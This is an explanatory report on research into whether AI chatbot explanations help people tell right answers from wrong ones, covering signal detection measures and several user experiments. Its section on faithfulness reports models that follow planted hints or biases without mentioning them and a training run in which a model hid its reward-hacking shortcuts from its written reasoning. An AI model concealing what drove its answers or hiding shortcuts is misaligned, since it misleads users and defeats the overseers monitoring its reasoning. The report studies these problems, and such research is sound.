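# How fluent AI explanations make wrong answers harder to reject

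## What an AI explanation is and what it was meant to do

When someone asks an AI chatbot a question, such as whether it is legal to collect rainwater in Colorado, it usually gives a paragraph or more of reasons along with its answer. Before chatbots became common, researchers were already asking whether such reasons help people use an AI system's answers well, and especially whether they help people notice wrong ones. Chatbots make this question harder because the language models behind them can produce a readable argument for a false conclusion as well as for a true one.

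In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT ten Wikipedia passages and the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. They asked it to explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true. They also asked it, with the same passages, to explain why the claim is false. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph each time.

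The claim is true. The supporting paragraph names Voyager 2, which flew past Neptune in August 1989, as the only spacecraft to have visited, and gives the number of known moons as 14. The refuting paragraph cites the same Wikipedia evidence and repeats the spacecraft, date and number of moons. But it concludes from proposals for future missions that more than one spacecraft has already visited, and it treats 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A careful reader can catch both mistakes without knowing anything about Neptune, but a hurried reader could miss them because the two paragraphs are about the same length and sound equally confident.

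When the researchers asked ChatGPT only whether the claim was true, it answered yes. It wrote the refuting paragraph because they had told it to argue against the claim, so the paragraph doesn't show what the model would have concluded without that instruction.

### Grounds for an answer, and accounts of how a model reached it

In this report, an explanation is text offered with an AI's answer as grounds for believing it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use the word in this everyday sense in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model produced it. Other researchers use the word only for an account of the model's own reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define an explanation as an account of why and how the model arrived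 at its output, and call it "faithful" if it identifies all the factors that made a causal difference and correctly describes how they fit together.

An explanation can give good grounds for an answer without describing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description gives sound grounds for the answer 95, since anyone can follow the method and check, but it is wrong as an account of what the model did. Conversely, a model that copied its answer from a hint and said so would give a faithful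 account but almost no grounds for believing the answer.

People, including researchers, often confuse the two senses. Barez and colleagues used the model GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on "chain of thought", the step-by-step text a model writes before answering. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on treating that text as a true account of the model's internal computation.

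Models can also produce the text beside an answer in different ways, and they often write it after the answer is fixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), one model, DeepSeek R1, answered hard exam problems in science and mathematics, and another, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments for those answers. V3 had no part in finding the answers, so its text doesn't record how R1 found them, though it may still give good reasons for them.

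A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Models write traces mainly because working through a problem in steps often improves the answer, so a trace is more likely to be part of the process that produced the answer than an explanation written afterwards. But users of the leading commercial systems rarely see the trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it, which is a separate text that leaves some of the trace out.

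Explanations in older experiments often contained no prose. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed people beer reviews that a program had classed as positive or negative, with the most influential words highlighted. In their pilot study, the program gave each word a learned weight and added the weights up, so the highlights came from the same weights that produced the verdict. A link to an outside source is more a place to check a reason than a reason in itself, and Kim and colleagues accordingly treat sources as a separate feature of a chatbot's reply.

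Kim and colleagues think chatbots probably explain themselves without being asked because people like explanations. Psychologists have found that people often look for explanations spontaneously and prefer longer, more detailed ones. Companies commonly tune their models on human ratings of rival replies, so the models learn to produce what raters like. This process doesn't require an explanation to help anyone find a mistake, and a rater who prefers a detailed reply may well prefer it even when it is wrong.

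### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Much of the evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drove its answer comes from one kind of test. Researchers add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether it does, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, the models argued for it in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

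Those older models did not have the long reasoning traces of later systems. Chen and colleagues tested two models that did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints to the answer in exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not a reason to trust it.

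Those results come from only two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hint-driven answers in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. These rates vary much more than the two earlier figures and are generally higher. They also depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

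Users usually read the final answer text, not the trace, and the answer text omits more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answer text would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of cases. Keyword searching is crude (the words included "source" and "pattern"), so the exact shares deserve less weight than the gap between the two texts.

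Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests that use them can overstate the problem. But the problem also appears without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with reasoning to match each time. However, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind has helped to move the field away from the belief that chain of thought is often unfaithful.

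Part of this disagreement is about what the text is for. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that a researcher who watches many traces for signs of misbehaviour can learn a great deal from them even if they are incomplete. A person deciding whether to accept one answer is in a worse position. The explanation may leave out what led to the answer, such as a tip from somebody who was only guessing, and the reader has no way to see the omission even when knowing about it would have changed their mind.

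Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well on a task without properly doing it. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating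 inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has also trained against written reasoning by accident several times.

### The original hope, and how to test it

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. The AI systems it first studied were good at one narrow job but opaque, and Palod and colleagues describe the aim of that period as raising users' trust. Bansal and colleagues describe a more demanding aim, which is that an explanation should help the person in charge know when to trust the AI's suggestion and when to be sceptical, for instance when the explanation doesn't "make sense".

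That hope holds only if explanations for wrong answers are visibly worse than those for right answers, and readers notice the difference and act on it. The first condition was at least plausible for highlighted words. If a program called a beer review positive because of the word "bitter", the highlight would reveal the mistake. The condition is less plausible for prose from a language model, which need not be tied to the calculation behind the answer in this way. Still, the refuting paragraph about Neptune visibly contradicts itself, so the hope is not foolish even for prose, though it takes experiments to find out whether it holds.

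In most of the experiments, a participant reads a question and an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and then accepts or rejects the answer. In some versions, the participant judges directly whether the AI is right. In others, including that of Bansal and colleagues, the participant gives their own final answer, which counts as acceptance if it matches the AI's. Each participant may see only one kind of reply or, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 people, a mixture.

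The researchers set how often the AI is right by choosing which of its answers to show. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems, four with a right answer from the AI and four with a wrong one, and paid a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement. They included so many errors because an AI that is right 95% of the time would give, on average, fewer than one wrong answer in eight problems, and a participant who accepted everything would look like an excellent judge. When half the answers are wrong, the same participant scores 50%. This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, since people who find errors in half the answers may become warier than they would be with an ordinary chatbot.

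The comparison group matters just as much. Suppose that people working alone answer 60% of questions correctly and the AI answers 80% correctly. People who copy the AI will score 80%, whether or not they read its explanations. Researchers who compared them with people who saw neither the answer nor the explanation would find a gain of 20 points, and might credit the explanation with all of it. To separate the explanation's effect from the answer's, a study needs an answer-only condition, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. Palod and colleagues include one, as do Kim and colleagues. Si and colleagues do not. Their participants saw the claim alone, with Wikipedia passages, or with various kinds of explanation, but never with only ChatGPT's verdict. Even with an answer-only condition, researchers have to count the AI's right and wrong answers separately, because an explanation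 that made people accept more of both could otherwise seem helpful.

This matters more when the AI is usually better than the person judging it. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help, and found that in every one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. A human overseer can improve on such a system only by catching the 13% of cases it gets wrong, but someone who is right barely more than half the time unaided has little knowledge to catch them with, and so has to judge the answer largely by the explanation.

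## Accepting more answers and telling right from wrong

Researchers who count an AI's right and wrong answers separately get two numbers for each group of participants. Right-answer acceptance (H) is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and wrong-answer acceptance (F) is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Someone who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%. When an explanation raises both H and F, people may have become better judges or only more willing to accept answers.

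### Two measures from signal detection theory

Psychologists met the same problem when they asked people to listen for faint tones. A listener with sharp hearing catches most of the tones, but so does a listener who always says "yes". Signal detection theory is the standard way to tell these two listeners apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives its formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

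Applying the theory to AI answers means assuming that each answer leaves a person with an impression, weak or strong, that it is right. The person accepts the answer if the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, but the strengths form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong. Discrimination is the distance between their peaks, and readiness to accept depends on where the person puts the cut-off.

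To get from the two shares to these quantities, researchers use a function called z. It turns a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. The formulas are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ (read "d-prime") of 0 means that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the cut-off lies halfway between the curves. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting them. d′ and c can change independently. Stanislaw and Todorov, for example, mention research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told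 guilty defendants from innocent ones.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this approach to people who oversee AI, and other researchers have since used it to study how people take AI advice.

The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Checking this requires graded ratings of confidence, not just accept-or-reject decisions. The formulas also fail when a share is 0% or 100%, because its z is infinite. A participant who sees only four right answers may accept all four, and the common fix is to enter 87.5% instead of 100%, which is a large correction. Pooling everybody's answers avoids this problem but is safe only if the participants are much alike. Small differences in d′ from small experiments therefore deserve little weight.

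### The same shift with a good AI and a poor one

In this invented example, people judge 100 answers from an AI, with or without explanations. Explanations raise the share of right answers they accept from 70% to 85%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
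|---|---|---|
| Right-answer acceptance (H) | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance (F) | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Readiness to accept (c) | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| **If the AI is right on 80 of 100** | | |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 12 |
| **If the AI is right on 40 of 100** | | |
| Correct decisions | 64 | 58 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 36 |

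People are no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they have lowered their cut-off for accepting an answer. With the better AI, this gives eight more correct decisions in every hundred, and a researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that explanations help. But people also accept 50% more wrong answers. With the poorer AI, the same change in behaviour gives six fewer correct decisions in every hundred. The gains and losses balance when the AI is right about 57% of the time, so the result of such an experiment can depend on which of the AI's answers the researchers chose to show.

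With the better AI, explanations lead people to accept 12 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, people are better off without the explanations, even though they score higher with them.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove that even when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of AI answers they accept, provided the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people who accept half its answers at random will make the correct decision 50% of the time, and people who accept 90% at random will do so 66% of the time. Anything that makes these people less inclined to object will therefore raise their expected accuracy and appear to improve their judgement, even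 though they are no better at spotting wrong answers.

Real experiments show similar patterns. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several kinds of data and found that explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain in appropriate reliance as a sign that people got better at telling the two apart.

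Accuracy can also stay level while the cut-off moves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people without AI, those who saw its recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present (c was 0.19 lower), as did those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty (0.34 lower). Here d′ and c describe judgements about the puzzle, not about the AI's answer, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people judge AI answers.

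Accepting an AI's answers more readily isn't bad in itself, since people often trust a good AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time overall. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it contradicted them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it contradicted them and was wrong. Out of every 100 cases, the AI contradicted people correctly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. By these averages, people ended up right in about 17 or 18 of those 34 disagreements, and would have been right in 21 if they had always accepted the AI's answer. An explanation that merely made them accept its answers more often would have improved their decisions.

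### When a convincing explanation is evidence

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much a convincing explanation should change their confidence in a proposed answer. The rule can be stated in terms of odds, where an answer with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1.

posterior odds = prior odds × P(explanation this convincing | right) / P(explanation this convincing | wrong)

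The prior odds are the odds that the answer is correct before the person reads the explanation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often correct answers come with explanations this convincing, divided by how often wrong answers do.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. The ratio of those two rates is 3, so a convincing explanation raises the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. An unconvincing explanation would be even more useful. It would accompany 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so it would lower the chance to 36%, and the reader should reject the answer.

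Now suppose that 85% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, and nothing else changes. The ratio is about 1.06, and a convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 81%. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the chance rises from 40% to 41%. A reader who rejected the bare answer but accepts it after reading the explanation has changed their mind on almost no evidence, however good the explanation seemed. A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do, and a reader who sees one answer at a time can't make that comparison.

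There is still one defensible reason to accept more answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people sometimes take explanations as a general sign of competence. Someone who assumed the AI was right half the time might reasonably raise that estimate after reading several expert-sounding replies, if systems that write such replies do tend to be more accurate. This changes the prior odds for all the AI's answers alike, so it can correct an underestimate but doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

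The best cut-off depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should accept an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, that means rejecting an answer only when the impression it makes is more than four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. People with the weak discrimination of the invented example would then accept about 98% of right answers and 92% of wrong ones. They would decide correctly 80.4% of the time, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. So if average accuracy is the only goal, a weak judge of a good AI should accept nearly all its wrong answers. Someone whose job is to catch errors can do it well only with a higher d′.

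### What other measures leave out

Few studies report d′ and c. Many instead say they measure "appropriate reliance". One common definition, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Researchers quantify this in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies since 2018 that measured it from behaviour, and they describe the measures as fragmented.

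Palod and colleagues report false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. (Precision is the share that are right.) A person who has accepted an answer wants to know this share, but it depends heavily on the AI. In the invented example without explanations, false trust is 12.5% with the better AI and 46% with the poorer one, though people behave identically with both. False trust can also fall while people accept more of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found that, compared with showing the answer alone, adding one-sided explanations, which argue only for the answer given, lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9% but raised wrong-answer acceptance from 54.2% to 58.0%. False trust fell because right-answer acceptance rose by more, from 60.4% to 74.0%.

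Schemmer and colleagues raise an objection that also applies to H and F. A person who already believes something will "accept" an AI answer that agrees with it, without having relied on the AI. They therefore have people answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again, and count only the cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. A perfect judge would score 100% on both.

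Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, but relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them). They conclude that the explanations made people less likely to reject good advice, and did not merely make them follow the AI more often.

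The data don't fully support that conclusion. The standard error on each figure is about three points, so self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose. People who saw no explanations kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they switched to the wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched to right advice 29.6% of the time. The two switching rates are similar, which suggests that these people were reluctant to change their minds rather than good at recognising bad advice. The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different reviews and partly from different people.

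Counting only disagreements also has drawbacks. If a person and the AI make the same mistake, and a fluent explanation removes the person's last doubt, neither measure captures that effect. The method also needs people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no first guess. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody commits to an answer first, and that people who do may cling to it.

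A stricter test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way, and their participants did not meet this standard: people with explanations were right 56.3% of the time, not significantly more often than in their own first answers. The test makes sense for deciding whether to put a human in charge of an AI, but it is a poor guide to what explanations do, because a team may beat both its members without any help from the explanations, or fail because the AI is very good. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers will be less accurate than the AI, no matter how well they choose what to reject.

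People can also reach the same accuracy in opposite ways. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people accept a random half of its answers and so decide correctly 50% of the time. One kind of explanation makes them accept only 30% of the answers, all of them right. Another makes them accept 90%, including every wrong one. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

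Asking people how much they trust the AI is easy, and many studies do it. In the hotel-review experiment, behaviour changed when explanations were added, but average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, and people who made more use of the explanations gave higher ones. Even a perfect trust rating would describe someone's attitude to the system as a whole, whereas catching errors requires trusting some answers more than others.

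### The argument against relying on explanations

The worry about fluent explanations rests on an argument in four steps:

1. The person cannot cheaply settle the question without the AI.
2. So they judge the answer by how convincing its explanation is.
3. Wrong answers come with explanations about as convincing as those for right answers.
4. So explanations raise acceptance of both, without improving discrimination.

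Steps 2 and 3 of the argument give a reason to expect people to be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they don't show that people will accept more answers. That would happen only if people also found an answer more convincing with an explanation than without one. This is plausible when the explanation is well written, but a clumsy one could lower acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

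Taken literally, the steps also predict a worse result than the one in the invented example. People who see a bare answer may have some faint knowledge of their own, which is why their d′ can be above zero. If they set that knowledge aside and judged only by explanations that were equally convincing for right and wrong answers, d′ would fall to about zero. It would stay level only if people kept using what they knew and each explanation pushed them towards acceptance by the same amount.

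Step 1 is false when people can work out the answer themselves or look it up in a few seconds. Palod and colleagues chose exam problems that were too hard for most of their participants so that Step 1 would hold. If explanations misled people just as much when they could easily check the answer, the cause would be something other than the difficulty of the question, such as lack of effort.

An experimenter could try to refute step 2 by keeping the answer fixed and varying the quality of the explanation. If acceptance hardly changed, people would be relying on something else, perhaps the AI's reputation or the mere presence of a paragraph. In Berger and colleagues' data, people mostly kept their first answer when the AI contradicted them, which suggests that people often give their own opinion more weight than the AI's, at least when they have one.

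Step 3 is a claim about likelihood ratios, so researchers can test it without asking people to accept or reject answers. They can ask people to rate how convincing explanations for right and wrong answers are, then compare the ratings. If explanations for wrong answers scored clearly lower, step 3 would be false. The raters need to be about as knowledgeable and attentive as the eventual readers, because a flaw that only an expert or a very patient reader would notice doesn't make the explanation less convincing to everyone else.

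Step 4 would fail if explanations raised d′ above its level in the answer-only condition, for instance if people accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. A rise in overall accuracy would not be enough to refute it. Neither would a fall in false trust alone, because some changes in the cut-off can lower false trust without changing d′.

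## Experiments that add an explanation to an AI answer

Step 4 of the argument predicts that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without helping them tell the two apart. Experiments can test this by including a condition in which people see only the answer. Any effect of the explanation is in addition to the effect of the answer itself, which can be very large.

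### The pull of the answer itself

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Only some participants could consult the AI, but all of them could answer "I don't know".

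In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. This confirmed a prediction that the researchers had preregistered, or put on record before collecting the data. In a repeat, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside each question without anyone having to ask for it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

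People with the AI were also less accurate and more confident. When no money depended on the result, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was about 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. These comparisons were exploratory, so the researchers had not predicted the differences, but they are far too large to be due to chance. Most people with the AI seem to have copied its answers. Two of the 18 stored replies used in the later experiments gave an answer that the researchers' marking scheme would accept (a green turtle and white football shirts), so someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%. In the three experiments that report accuracy, people with the AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

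Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, researchers paid some people ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. Among people who had the AI, those with the incentive consulted it an average of 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 without the incentive, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. But they said "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive and no AI.

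Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But only the researchers knew how unreliable the tool was, and it wasn't foolish for a participant to expect a chatbot to know more about films than they did. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

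None of the five experiments varied the explanation, so they can't show what an explanation adds. The stored replies were one or two sentences long and often included supporting detail. One said a character drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when she actually drives a Toyota, and called the car a notable part of her "practical and resourceful nature". The detail may have made the reply more convincing, or "a Fiat 500" alone might have been just as convincing. Finding out would require a condition in which participants saw the answer without any explanation.

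### Highlighted words and short arguments

Bansal and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments to make this comparison. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews of each kind and on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions.

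The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation in one of three styles. One-sided explanations supported only the AI's answer, while two-sided explanations also made a case for the runner-up. Adaptive explanations were one-sided when the AI's confidence was high and two-sided when it was low. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted phrases. For the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct options from a study guide and wrote the arguments for wrong options themselves, in the same tone. Of the three tasks, the LSAT therefore comes closest to what a chatbot user reads.

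No style of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with one-sided ones. Average accuracy stayed level because one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both beer reviews and LSAT questions. In a task with only two possible answers, such as judging a review, this means people accepted the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

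In a pilot study on beer reviews, two-sided highlights had a similar but weaker effect. In the main experiment, people judging beer reviews did better with adaptive explanations than with one-sided ones when the AI was wrong, and better than with two-sided ones when the AI was right. The effect was smaller on the other two tasks, and overall accuracy didn't improve on any of the three. It also didn't improve when a researcher, rather than software, chose the highlighted phrases. On beer reviews, though, 70% of people who saw these hand-picked adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

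Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people with one-sided explanations were 5% more accurate than the comparison group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they could quickly learn that the AI was not worth following. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task. This fits step 1 of the argument, that explanations mislead people who can't easily settle the question themselves.

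The split between right and wrong answers deserves some caution. None of the researchers' four hypotheses concerned it, and they describe it without significance tests. The AI was wrong about only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions, so a different set of reviews and questions might have given a different result.

The lack of change in overall accuracy is weak evidence too. Only eight of the 50 answers were wrong, so if explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, which is hard to detect in groups of 100. The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence score, which was an unusually good clue to its mistakes. In each set of reviews, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 where its confidence was lower and on one of the 25 where it was higher. So the experiment tested whether explanations add anything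 to a useful confidence score, which is a harder test than whether they add anything to an answer alone.

### Paragraphs written by ChatGPT

In a preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the kind of explanation that chatbots give. They chose 12 yes-or-no or either-or questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and used its replies as the explanations. For the answer-only version, they kept only the first sentence of each reply. They also made versions with three links to real, mostly accurate outside sources.

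Each of the 308 participants saw eight replies from an invented AI called Theta, one for each combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Participants received a flat fee and never learned which answers were right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, using the formulas for discrimination and readiness to accept.

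| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

With the answer alone, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. This results from how the researchers chose the questions. If most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer must look more plausible to them than the right one.

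When replies had no sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Chance alone could produce the 4.6-point increase. But when replies had sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, and the average of the two increases, 6.7 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations lowered c by about 0.25 with or without sources. They raised d′ by 0.17 without sources and lowered it by 0.05 with them, and both changes are within the range of chance. These results are very close to the prediction in step 4.

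Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This directly supports step 3, the claim that wrong answers come with explanations about as convincing as those for right ones, at least for these questions and readers. The explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

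Explanations may increase acceptance partly because people distrust a bare answer. In a closing questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". People are used to chatbots that write a paragraph, so they may take a single sentence for a fault. An experimenter could test this by adding a paragraph that was on topic but gave no reasons. If that paragraph raised acceptance as much as a real explanation did, the increase would not be due to the reasons in the explanation.

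Links to sources, by contrast, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On their own, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong and people had links, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links' content may not account for all of that gap. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which cancelled most of the links' benefit for those answers.

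Whether people are more accurate with sources alone or explanations alone depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, and people were more accurate with sources (52.6%) than with explanations (47.7%). If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be more accurate with explanations (72.1%) than with sources (69.2%). They would be equally accurate with either if the AI were right about 75% of the time.

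Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but not the contradictions, which ChatGPT happened to produce for three questions. People may have accepted fewer of those wrong answers because the questions were easier.

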